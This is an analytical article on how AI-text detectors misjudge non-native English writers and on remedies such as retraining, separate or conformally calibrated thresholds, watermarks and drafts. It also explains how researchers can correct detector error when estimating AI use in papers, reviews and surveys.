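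As polished drafts become normal, a detector's measured false positive rate can depend more on how AI-generated text is defined than on the detector. Suppose 40% of non-native writers have a chatbot correct their own drafts, and a detector flags 30% of the corrected drafts and 6% of the others. The group's false positive rate is 15.6% if corrected drafts count as human-written and 6% if they count as AI-generated. Polishing could instead lower the flag rate, as it did in the 2023 experiment when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays.

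### New authors and new language

No published study appears to have tracked a detector's false positive rates for native and non-native writers separately as the population of writers it checked changed. Isley and colleagues had six years of admissions essays, but they could measure false positives only in the cycles before ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues' estimates for 2021 and 2022 come closest, because almost anything their method labelled as AI-generated before ChatGPT was an error. They stayed fairly stable in both groups of countries and were slightly higher in the English-speaking ones, the opposite of the TOEFL result. But two years is a short time, the groups are based on where authors work, not their first language, and a method that estimates prevalence may make different errors from a detector that judges single papers.

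The simulation by Ren and colleagues covers a longer period. A classifier's false positive rate on human-written sentences from arXiv abstracts rose from 14.1% in 2010 to 26.6% in 2020. But the simulation compares abstracts from different years, so it doesn't distinguish a change in authors from a change in language.

The population of arXiv authors changed a great deal over that decade. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), which covers 1,456,403 articles up to 2018, shows that the numbers of articles and authors doubled every six years. If that growth continued to 2020, arXiv had about three times as many authors in 2020 as in 2010, so at least two-thirds of the 2020 authors had not posted in 2010. Over the past 30 years, the archive's focus has also moved from high-energy physics towards computer science, where papers use quite different vocabulary.

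The weighted average shows roughly how much of the rise could come from changes in who is writing. If there are two groups and each group's rate stays fixed, the change in the overall rate equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' rates. The East Asia and Pacific share of AI papers rose by 9 percentage points in five years. For that shift to raise the overall rate by 12.5 points, the gap between the regions' rates would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Even a 30-point shift would need a gap of about 42 points. A change in the mix of countries is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but changes in country, field and experience could together explain a good part of it.

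Researchers could separate the two causes with existing data. They could score abstracts by people who posted in both 2010 and 2020, which would show how much the same authors' writing had changed. They could also reweight the 2020 abstracts to match the mix of fields in 2010, since arXiv records each paper's subject. To compare native and non-native authors, they would have to ask authors for their first language.

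## Attempts to reduce or limit false positives

Developers can lower a detector's false positive rate by changing how they train it, and schools can do so by changing which scores they flag. Most of these remedies make the detector miss more AI-generated text, and few have been tested on writing by English learners.

### Retraining on wrongly flagged texts

Pangram's developers retrain their detector on human texts that it wrongly flagged, a method they call hard negative mining. Emi and Spero adopted it because adding random texts stopped helping at about 40,000 examples of each type, when the network already classified most documents correctly and learned little from them. The developers picked up to 10,000 wrongly flagged documents of each type from a pool that included 165,000 learners' texts.

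| Human texts held back from training | FPR before mining | FPR after mining |
|---|---|---|
| Learners of English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Average of ten types | 2.29% | 0.02% |

This is a large improvement, but the test documents came from the same pool as the training documents. When Emi and Spero kept all email out of training, the detector flagged 0.8% of a large collection of business emails, about forty times its average rate. After training on part of that collection, it flagged none of 1,000 other emails. The detector could likewise flag essays more often when they come from learners whose writing differs from the essays in the pool.

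Emi and Spero don't give detection rates before and after mining, so it is unclear how much more AI text the detector missed as a result. Any increase was probably small for ordinary chatbot output, since the finished detector caught more than 97% of the text from each of eight models at a false positive rate of 1%. But when Ren and colleagues searched for a rewriting prompt that would get AI text past Pangram, the best one cut its detection rate from 96% to 27%. That weakness may have nothing to do with mining, because anyone who can query a fixed detector can search for AI text that it misses.

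In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov is much more pessimistic about training as a remedy. Smirnov tried six kinds of fix on three network designs, and none stopped the detectors from over-flagging formal human prose without also making them worse at detecting text from unfamiliar AI models. Smirnov also found that public detectors that were better at detecting text from unfamiliar models tended to be less fair to formal writers (rank correlation −0.85). But that comparison excluded 20 detectors that did poorly on both counts, and excluding them tends to produce a negative correlation by itself.

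Pangram's results don't fit a strict limit of this kind. In 2024 it caught over 99% of the text from seven open models it hadn't trained on. Two years later, though, it missed most GPT 5.4 abstracts, so the conflict Smirnov describes may be real but milder for a detector with far more training data.

### Separate thresholds

A school can't retrain a commercial detector, but it can set its own threshold if the product shows a score. In the earlier example with two normal curves, learners' scores are 0.8 standard deviations higher than native writers'. Raising the threshold by that amount for learners alone would equalise the false positive rates. The table shows the result for 1,000 texts from each group, of which 100 are AI-generated.

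| | One threshold | Separate thresholds | One higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native writers wrongly flagged | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Learners wrongly flagged | 54 | 9 | 9 |
| AI texts caught, native writers | 90 | 90 | 69 |
| AI texts caught, learners | 90 | 69 | 69 |

Separate thresholds avoid falsely flagging 45 honest learners but miss 21 more AI texts. They also replace one inequality with another, because a learner who hands in a chatbot's essay now has a 31% chance of escaping detection, compared with 10% for a native writer. Separate thresholds would avoid this only if the AI texts that learners hand in also scored higher, and there is little reason to expect that when learners and native writers paste in answers from the same chatbot.

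*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) shows that, for classifiers in general, setting a separate threshold for each group achieves an essentially optimal trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A more complex rule using the same detector scores would therefore not do much better.

The best-known attempt to apply this idea to AI-text detectors is FairOPT, which Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues present in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025). They sort texts into 60 groups by length, formality, positive or negative sentiment, and a personality type that another classifier infers from the prose. The algorithm starts every group at the same threshold, adjusts each threshold in small steps, and stops when accuracy is high enough and the gaps between groups are small enough.

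Across nine detectors, the largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups fell from 95 to 43 percentage points, while average accuracy barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.4%. That accuracy is too low for use in schools, since guessing would score 50% on this balanced test set. The 43-point gap is also too large, although some of it must be due to chance because each group had only about 40 human-written test texts.

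Much of the improvement may also have come from stricter thresholds for everyone. In a simpler version with 15 groups, FairOPT's learned thresholds were all between about 0.97 and 0.998, compared with 0.5 in the baseline. On a balanced test set, if the false positive rate falls and accuracy stays the same, the detection rate must fall by the same amount. Jung and colleagues didn't group texts by the writer's language background, so their experiment doesn't show whether learners would benefit.

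*MoSEs* (2025) estimates a separate threshold for each text from its linguistic statistics and meaning. A school using such a method wouldn't need to ask students about themselves. The method would protect English learners only if the measured features identified the kind of prose that the detector misjudges.

### Sorting students by first language

A more lenient threshold for learners would require a school to record who they are. First language is only a rough guide to how well a student writes in English, and a student who plans to use a chatbot would have a reason to claim to be a learner. Federally funded schools in the United States may not discriminate by national origin, which is closely tied to first language. A student might use that rule to challenge separate thresholds, or a single threshold that flags learners more often.

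In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) nevertheless recommends auditing the detector and then setting a threshold for each group. The university would collect essays that it knows students wrote themselves and divide them by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment. It would then measure the false positive rate in each group and the detection rate on AI essays for the same assignments, and use the detector only for the groups and tasks where it performs well enough.

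The audit is easier to defend than the separate thresholds because it needs language information only from students who volunteer their essays, and the university can respond to a bad result by dropping the detector for everyone on that assignment. However, the audit needs many essays. Detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1% and 2% takes more than 2,000 from each group.

### Conformal calibration

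Instead of trusting a vendor's threshold, a school could set one from its own sample of human writing in a way that limits false positives. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, apply a general statistical method for this, conformal prediction, to AI-text detectors. The basic version has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ texts that people certainly wrote.
2. Run the detector on them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
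3. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, $\alpha$, and use as the threshold the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

4. Flag a new text only if its score is above that threshold.

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 human essays and a limit of 1%, $k$ is 990, so nine of the essays score above the threshold. A new human essay from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The school flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score curve or the quality of the detector, so even a useless detector would meet the limit, though it would catch almost no AI text.

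Limiting the false positive rate to 1% requires at least 99 human-written texts for calibration, and the threshold can vary widely from one small sample to another. The method guarantees the limit only on average over all the samples a school might have drawn, so one school's rate can exceed it. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated the method with a 1% limit. In 95% of trials, the actual false positive rate was between 0.02% and 3.7% with 100 calibration texts, and between 0.6% and 1.4% with 2,000.

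A strict limit on false positives can make detectors miss many AI texts. Zhu and colleagues held the false positive rate to 0.5% on a large test collection and found that Fast-DetectGPT caught 51% of AI texts and Binoculars 70%. Calibrating separately for texts of different lengths raised these detection rates to 69% and 84%.

### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument holds only if new human texts come from the same source as the calibration texts. If a university calibrates on essays by native writers and then admits many English learners, the false positive rate for the learners is 6% in the two-curve example, despite the 1% limit. Zhu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they calibrated Binoculars on one type of text, such as news or abstracts, and tested it on others.

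Students can also break the guarantee. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that if someone queries the detector before choosing which human document to submit, this changes how the test texts are selected, so the ranking argument may no longer apply. For example, a student might run two drafts through a detector and submit the one with the lower score, though this would lower the false positive rate.

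Calibrating on a mixture of writers doesn't guarantee that the false-positive limit holds for each group. Suppose that 80% of the human calibration essays are by native writers and 20% by learners, with the same two curves. A threshold that flags 1% of the mixture flags about 0.4% of the native writers' essays and 3.3% of the learners'. The university could correctly report a 1% limit even though it flags learners about eight times as often. Janga and Zhan found a larger gap between types of text. For 50-token passages, one pooled threshold with a 5% limit flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia text and 0.8% of human news text.

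The obvious fix is to calibrate the detector separately for learners. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that this requires enough documents from the group and permission to use the information that defines it. For small groups, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, propose borrowing essays from the majority. If a score is five times as common among learners as among all writers, a calibration essay with that score gets five times the weight. But the weights are estimates, and they are likely to be least reliable for the rare high scores that determine the threshold.

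Even separate calibration protects the average learner, not every learner. Garland shows what it would cost to limit the false positive rate to $\alpha_0$ for each individual student:

$$\text{detection rate} \leq \alpha_0 + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance between AI text and the writing of the student who comes closest to it. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the limit on false positives is 1%, a detector given only one finished text can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

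The theorem is sound, but nobody has measured $\delta$, and Garland's case for small values relies partly on the 61% false positive rate in the 2023 experiment. A bad detector can produce a high rate as easily as a real overlap between the two kinds of text can. If some detector catches 95% of AI texts and flags 1% of a group's human texts, $\delta$ for that group must be at least 0.94, and the theorem's limit barely restricts average accuracy for the group. A few students in the group could still write much more like a chatbot than the rest.

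### Declining to judge

Short texts are harder to classify because many detectors average a statistic over the tokens, and an average over few tokens varies more. Janga and Zhan work out what happens when a user sets a threshold for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ on texts of $n_0$ tokens and applies it to texts of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens has a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. The formula assumes that the average score of human text doesn't change with length, which was true for Binoculars but not for a simple log-likelihood detector. At a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 29% of ten-token human passages.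 The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1% of them but lost most of its detection rate.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length reduces false positives, but short texts still give a detector little evidence. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested this method, combined with training on shorter texts, on 50-word excerpts in Kazakh. The false positive rate fell to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 67% of AI excerpts.

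Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that returns no verdict when a detector catches too little AI text at a given length. When they required a detection rate of 80% at a 5% false positive rate, none of their three detectors qualified at any length up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The best, Binoculars, reached 59%. They estimate that the log-likelihood detector would need about 1,100 tokens to qualify. They didn't test learners' writing, which could need different limits.

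A minimum length, such as Turnitin's 300 words, prevents false positives on shorter texts, including those by learners who write less in the same time, but it also means that all short AI texts go undetected.

A school could also decline to judge borderline scores. In the two-curve example, suppose it labels scores between the original threshold and the higher one "uncertain". About 5% of learners' human essays fall in that band, compared with 0.9% of native writers' essays. If the label has no consequences, the school has in effect adopted the higher threshold and will miss the 21% of AI texts in the band. If teachers treat the label as grounds for suspicion, learners who wrote their own essays will face it about six times as often as native writers who did.

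### Watermarks

All these remedies use a score that depends on how a person writes. A watermark avoids this by adding a signal to the AI text. In one common scheme, before generating each token, the model uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide its vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then slightly favours green tokens. The detector uses the same key to count the green tokens in a text.

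People don't know the watermark key, so about half their tokens should be green by chance, however plainly or elaborately they write. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. Flagging texts with 117 or more green tokens gives a false positive rate of about 1% for both learners and native writers, and setting this threshold requires no sample of human writing. If the model picks green tokens 65% of the time, its texts average 130 green tokens and the detector catches about 98% of them. Repeated phrases complicate the calculation because they get the same colours each time, so a careful detector counts each one only once.

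Watermarking works only for models whose owners add a watermark and let someone check for it. Emi and Spero considered it impractical in 2024, partly because several models without watermarks were already freely available. Paraphrasing can also evade it. Ghosal and colleagues explain that the limit set by total variation distance applies to paraphrased text too. If the distance between the paraphrases and human writing is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 21% of the paraphrases.

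Watermarks can also be unfair to learners when a teacher allows some AI help. Xie and colleagues had two small watermarked language models edit 8,884 TOEFL essays by non-native writers and 385 essays by native writers. In one simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 4% of the unedited essays but 25.5% of those in which the model had corrected only the grammar. The watermark signal was stronger in the non-native writers' essays because the model changed more of their words.

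Two students could both follow the rules and still be flagged at very different rates. If a chatbot supplies a fifth of the tokens in one student's corrected draft and half in the other's, then by a rough calculation the green-token test above would flag the first draft about 7% of the time and the second about 41%.

Xie and colleagues address this with conformal calibration, in which the teacher takes old essays, has the model make the permitted corrections, and sets the threshold from the corrected essays' watermark scores. In their simulation, this flagged 4.7% of the essays that followed the rules, within the 5% limit. It caught clear violations easily, but the scores for minor violations overlapped with those for permitted editing. Learners' essays would still need their own calibration, for which Xie and colleagues propose the weighting method.

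### Drafts and keystroke records

Garland's limits apply to detectors that analyze a single finished text, so Garland recommends collecting other evidence, such as drafts, oral examinations and samples of each student's earlier writing. Unlike a score for the final text, a version history can show how an argument developed over several days. It can clear a student whose prose resembles a chatbot's for any reason.

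These records do not prove whether a student used a chatbot. A student can retype an AI-written essay or ask the chatbot for rough drafts, and an honest student may have written offline and kept only the last version. Keystroke logs are harder to fake because they also record pauses and deletions. But software that flags suspicious typing would have its own false positive rate, which a school would have to measure, including for English learners.

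Keystroke logging is also much more intrusive than checking a finished essay. It records sentences the student chose not to share, when they worked, and their typing rhythm, which can help identify them. Keeping ordinary drafts reveals less, particularly if students hold the files themselves and show them only when someone questions their work.

Asking students for other evidence that they wrote their essays could also burden learners more heavily. Someone who drafts in Korean, translates the draft and pastes it into an English document leaves a record that looks like copying from a chatbot. Long pauses to look up words could also look suspicious. An oral examination tests spoken English along with knowledge of the essay, and a comparison with last year's writing could count against a student whose English has improved quickly. If a school asks for such evidence only after a detector flags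 an essay, learners who are flagged more often will also have to defend themselves more often, even if all of them are cleared.

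## Using detectors in research

A university can ask a flagged student for drafts, but researchers who scan two million papers can't ask every author. For many purposes they don't need to. To measure how much of a field's writing comes from AI, for example, they only need to estimate the share across the whole collection. Wrong verdicts on individual texts do little harm to that estimate if the researchers know how common such errors are.

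Researchers have two main ways to estimate how much of a collection of texts was written by AI. Some run a detector on every text and count how many it flags. Others compare word frequencies in the whole collection with those in known human and AI writing, without classifying individual texts.

### Counting flagged texts

Counting texts written with AI is simpler, and researchers have done it for papers, peer reviews, web pages and news. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit by Russell and colleagues, who detected AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in summer 2025.

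A raw count mixes AI texts that the detector caught with human texts that it wrongly flagged. If $\pi$ is the true share of AI texts and $D$ is the detection rate, the flagged share $F$ is

$$F = \pi D + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{F - \text{FPR}}{D - \text{FPR}}$$

If 10% of texts are AI-generated and a detector catches 90% of them, with a false positive rate of 2%, it flags 9% + 1.8% = 10.8% of all texts. Subtracting 2% and dividing by 88% (the 90% detection rate minus the 2% false positive rate) recovers the true 10%.

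The correction works only with current error rates. Suppose true use stays at 10%, but the overall false positive rate rises from 2% to 3.5% because non-native writers now produce more of the texts. The flagged share rises to 12.2%, which looks like growth in AI use. Correcting with the old rate gives an estimate of about 11.5% instead of 10%, so the correction removes none of the false growth.

An outdated detection rate can cause a larger error, in the opposite direction. In tests by Nakajima and Mizuno, detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a tenth of texts are AI-generated, and their authors all switch to GPT-5 from a model whose texts the detector catches 90% of the time. The flagged share falls from 9.9% to 3.6%, and correcting it with the old detection rate gives an estimate of 2.9%. The researchers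 would report that AI use had fallen by about 70% when it hadn't changed.

Testing a detector on the data it was trained on also distorts the correction, because it makes the detection rate look too high. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that its main detector's detection rate on fully AI-generated English text fell from 89.9% to 72.5% when such data was excluded. By the paper's calculation, using the higher rate would have underestimated AI use by roughly 20%.

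No correction helps if a detector flags human and AI texts at nearly the same rate, because the denominator is then close to zero and the flagged share hardly depends on how much AI text there is. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that counting the sentences flagged by RADAR or Fast-DetectGPT gave almost the same estimate whatever share of the test sentences came from AI.

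### Fitting word frequencies

The best-known alternative comes from the Stanford team behind the TOEFL experiment. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used it to estimate how much AI text there was in peer reviews for AI conferences:

1. They collected reviews that people wrote before ChatGPT.
2. They gave a language model the reviewed papers and the reviewers' instructions, which produced a matching set of AI reviews.
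3. For each adjective, they calculated the share of human sentences that contain it and the share of AI sentences that do. They left out technical keywords.
4. They calculated how probable each sentence in the new reviews would be if a person had written it, $P(x_i)$, and if a model had, $Q(x_i)$. Each figure is a product of the probabilities that the sentence contains the adjectives it does and lacks the ones it doesn't.
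5. They found the AI share $\alpha$ that makes all $n$ sentences together most probable, which means maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big]$$

Suppose the method used only one word, "intricate", which appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 3% of the new sentences. The best fit is then $\alpha$ = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. The correction for flagged texts uses the same formula, with the share of texts flagged in place of the share of sentences containing the word.

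Using many adjectives makes the estimate steadier, but it still requires accurate figures for how often human writers use each one. Suppose the new authors use "intricate" in 2% of the sentences they write themselves, and AI still writes 20% of all sentences. The word then appears in 3.8% of sentences, and the estimate rises to 28%.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews with known AI shares. Its estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR, the conference it was trained on, and within 2.4 points for two other conferences. The best classifier they compared it with had errors of up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively.

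On real reviews, the estimate rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards for ICLR, and from 1.9% to 9.1% for NeurIPS. The highest estimate was 16.9%, for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, but there were no earlier reviews for a baseline. The estimate for the *Nature* family of journals did not rise significantly.

These percentages refer to sentences, so an estimate of 10% could mean that AI wrote one review in ten or a tenth of every review. When the researchers had ChatGPT proofread human-written reviews, the estimate barely changed, so non-native reviewers who use a chatbot only to correct their grammar add little to it.

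Liang and colleagues warn that a large change in the share of non-native reviewers could make the estimates less accurate. The older reviews they used included many by non-native writers, so the method can work with a stable mix of native and non-native writers. It is less reliable with change over time, as Ren and colleagues showed when it labelled 15.1% of sentences from 2020 abstracts as AI-generated.

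The AI frequencies can become outdated too. The use of adjectives such as "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate" jumped in the 2024 reviews, and some authors have since learned to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini not to use four notorious words, including "intricate", it used them less but did not stop entirely. A method that still relies on the 2024 adjectives could therefore miss AI use, while changes in human writing push its estimate up, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Geng and Trotta recommend measuring more common words, which authors are less likely to edit out.

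The method is more reliable when the estimated change is much larger than the baseline error. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated AI share rose from a false-positive baseline of 1.5% to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Human writing is very unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the rise.

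A smaller difference between groups of complaints is less certain. By late 2024, estimated AI use was 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. If each kind of area supplied half the complaints, an average baseline of 1.5% could combine 3% in areas with fewer graduates and 0% in areas with more. That would produce a gap of about 2.5 points even if AI use were the same in both. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but ruling it out requires a separate baseline for each kind of area.

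### Comparing native and non-native writers

Suppose native and non-native writers both use AI for 10% of their texts, and the detector catches 90% of those texts in each group. The invented false positive rates of 1% for native writers and 6% for non-native writers then give these results:

| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged share | 9.9% | 14.4% |
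| Corrected with the overall FPR of 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Corrected with each group's own FPR | 10% | 10% |

The flagged shares suggest that non-native writers use AI almost 50% more than native writers. Correcting both groups with the overall error rate widens the gap from 4.5 points to 5.2. A study could therefore correct for detector error and still report a difference in behaviour that doesn't exist.

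Differences in the detection rate can have the same effect, for example if one group uses chatbots to translate whole abstracts and the other uses them to polish a few phrases.

### Abstracts submitted to cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research checked manuscripts submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that a detector found AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024, 10% of the methods sections and 4.8% of the reviewers' comments. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to have used AI.

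The main safeguard is a large set of earlier manuscripts. Of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, the detector flagged 40, or 0.22%. Evanko and Di Natale don't break these errors down by country, but there are too few to matter much. Even if half the abstracts came from non-English-speaking countries and all 40 errors were among them, their false positive rate would be only 0.43%.

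The gap in 2024 was far larger. If the two groups submitted equal numbers of abstracts, a twofold difference and an average of 23% mean that about 15% of abstracts from English-speaking countries were flagged, compared with 31% from other countries. False positives alone could explain that gap only if their rate for authors in non-English-speaking countries had risen from less than 0.5% to about 18% in two years. Human writing is very unlikely to have changed that much in one group and not the other.

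Missed AI text is a more serious possibility. The detector could not distinguish AI-generated text from text that AI had translated or edited. If 31% of authors in both groups used AI, but those in English-speaking countries used it so lightly that the detector caught only half of them and all of the users elsewhere, the flagged shares would again be about 15% and 31%. The study is therefore strong evidence that abstracts from non-English-speaking countries contained more detectable AI text, but weaker evidence that more authors in those countries used AI.

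The journals required authors to disclose AI use, which could have provided a second measure. But fewer than 25% of authors did so, according to a *Nature* report cited in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). That is too few to measure how common AI use is. Researchers could still use the disclosures to estimate the detection rate for each group of countries, by checking how often the detector flags papers whose authors disclosed AI use. This would probably overestimate the rate, because authors who disclose may use AI more heavily than those who don't.

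### Biomedical papers by country

With the word-frequency method, Liu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in biomedical papers: AI use grew by 2 percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones. Detector error could explain that difference only if it grew faster in the non-English-speaking countries. An estimated 82% of sentences were still human-written by 2024, so the false positive rate would have had to rise by about 2.4 points more in those countries. In the arXiv simulation, the same method's error rose by an average of 1.3 points a year. At that rate, it would rise 2.6 points over two years in English-speaking countries, and would have to rise about 5 points in the others to explain the difference. Human writing could have changed twice as fast in one group, though nothing suggests it did, so the 2-point difference does not by itself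 establish that AI use grew faster in non-English-speaking countries.

The differences between individual countries are harder to attribute to changes in human writing. The estimated AI share rose by 10.2 points in papers from China and 3.5 points in papers from the Netherlands, which has the highest English proficiency in the index Liu and colleagues used. Changes in human writing would explain that gap only if China's false positive rate had risen by about 8 points more than the Netherlands'. Across countries, growth in AI use was strongly associated with lower English proficiency (rank correlation −0.65). Proficiency is also associated with other things that affect AI use, such as the number of junior researchers, so language may not be the only cause.

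### Output after the first flagged paper

A third study examines the effect of AI on output. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed 168,553 authors who posted preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) or SSRN (mostly social science). They ran a word-frequency detector on the abstracts and counted each author as adopting AI in the month of their first flagged abstract.

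After authors adopted AI, their monthly output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with authors who had no flagged papers. The researchers used authors' names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker.

| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

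Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI raises output most for people who find it hard to write in English. They acknowledge that their detector is imperfect and that the timing of AI adoption may depend on how productive an author is. The article gives no false positive rates for individual groups of authors.

The timing problem turns out to be serious. An author who posts five papers in a month has five chances of a flag, while an author who posts none has no chance. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, give the probability of at least one flag among $n$ papers, if the detector flags each with probability $p$:

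$$q(n) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month, and the months before it, which by definition contain no flags, tend to be quiet. If authors post one paper a month on average, at random, and each paper has a 30% chance of being flagged, the formulas in the comment give an average of 0.7 papers in the month before the first flag, 1.86 in the month of the flag and 1 in each later month. Their output seems to rise by 43% between the month before the flag and the months after it, although their underlying posting rate hasn't changed.

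Renault and colleagues reproduced the arXiv result with their own version of the detector, then replaced the detector with flags that contain no information about AI. The percentages below are converted from their average coefficients.

| What triggers a flag | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI-text detector | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| Chance | 35% |
| The AI-text detector, on papers from before ChatGPT | 12% |

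Kusumegi and colleagues' results are thus not good evidence that AI increased output, though Renault and colleagues don't claim that it had no effect.

The same flaw could produce the difference between language groups. In the simple version of the comment's formula, the false rise in output is $1/(1-p) - 1$, where $p$ is the share of papers the detector flags. Flag rates of 10% for one group and 19% for another would give false rises of 11% and 23%. That 12-point gap is nearly as large as the 14-point gap reported for arXiv. It would appear whether the second group's extra flags were false positives or correct detections, so even a perfect detector would not solve the problem. The gaps on bioRxiv and SSRN are more than 40 points and would need much larger differences in flag rates. Renault and colleagues didn't test either archive or compare language groups, so it remains unknown how much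 of those gaps is real.

### Designs that hold up better

The study of web pages has the best safeguards of any discussed here, although it compares the languages of pages rather than writers' first languages. The team measured false positives on pages from 2019 to 2021, separately by language, length, type of website and how central the site is in the web's network of links. The open version of Pangram, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

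A study that simply counted flags, without correcting for each group's error rates, would probably have reported that AI text was more common on bilingual pages than on English-only ones, the reverse of the corrected result. With the older false positive rates and a detection rate of 72.5%, the detector would have flagged about 27% of the English-only pages and 37% of the bilingual ones. The corrected estimates for August 2026 are 32.8% for English-only pages and 20.2% for bilingual ones.

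A second detector helps most if it makes different mistakes. For English text, the team combined the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with the zero-shot detector Binoculars. On 1.77 million older English pages, the two wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The team left the commercial Pangram 4 out of the main estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as the open model, so including both would have meant counting the same evidence twice.

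Using several detectors also protects a study's results from depending on one very bad detector. Park and colleagues found that false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same kind of manuscript. Averaging 13 such detectors would not help much, but a finding is more credible if it holds across two or three well-calibrated detectors of different types.

Researchers can remove the effect of newcomers by following the same authors over time, as Liu and colleagues did in one analysis and Kosch and colleagues did for CHI papers. The results can still reflect changes in how those authors write.

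No design can measure the false positive rate on unverified text from 2026, so studies should report a range of estimates for the share of papers that are AI-written. Suppose a detector flags 14.4% of a group's recent papers, catches 90% of AI text, and wrongly flagged 6% of the group's papers before 2022. The corrected estimate is that 10% of the recent papers are AI-written. It becomes about 12% if the false positive rate has since fallen to 4%, and about 8% if the rate has risen to 8%. Reporting "8% to 12%" is more defensible than reporting 10%, and it makes clear that a 2-point difference from another group means little.

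The size of the baseline also matters. If the 6% comes from only 100 older papers, sampling error alone can move the corrected estimate by about 5 percentage points either way. With 2,000 papers, it can move the estimate by about 1 point.

### Removing flagged answers and documents

Some uses of detectors make mistakes hard to correct later. Researchers who run online surveys and people who build text collections might delete answers or documents that a detector flags, because they want people's own words. The deleted text doesn't appear in the results, so readers can't see who wrote it.

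With the invented rates, deleting flagged answers removes 1% of the answers that native writers wrote themselves and 6% of those that non-native writers wrote themselves. That changes the sample only a little, but surveys often have several open questions. If a survey has ten, and the researchers drop anyone with even one flagged answer, they could lose 10% of the honest native writers and 46% of the honest non-native ones. Those figures assume independent errors, but one person's answers share a style, so the real loss among non-native writers would be between 6% and 46%. Survey answers also tend to be short, which makes detectors less reliable.

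Such losses can change a survey's findings. Suppose 20% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers say that a landlord has treated them unfairly, and the honest respondents are split equally between the two groups. The correct overall figure is 30%. The largest losses above would lower it to 27.5%, so the survey would underestimate the problem because some of the people affected were excluded for how they write.

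Deleting flagged texts can also skew the sample of non-native writers. In the ICNALE essays, Binoculars probably flagged those by stronger learners several times as often as those by weaker ones, so a collection cleaned with it would make learners' English look worse than it is.

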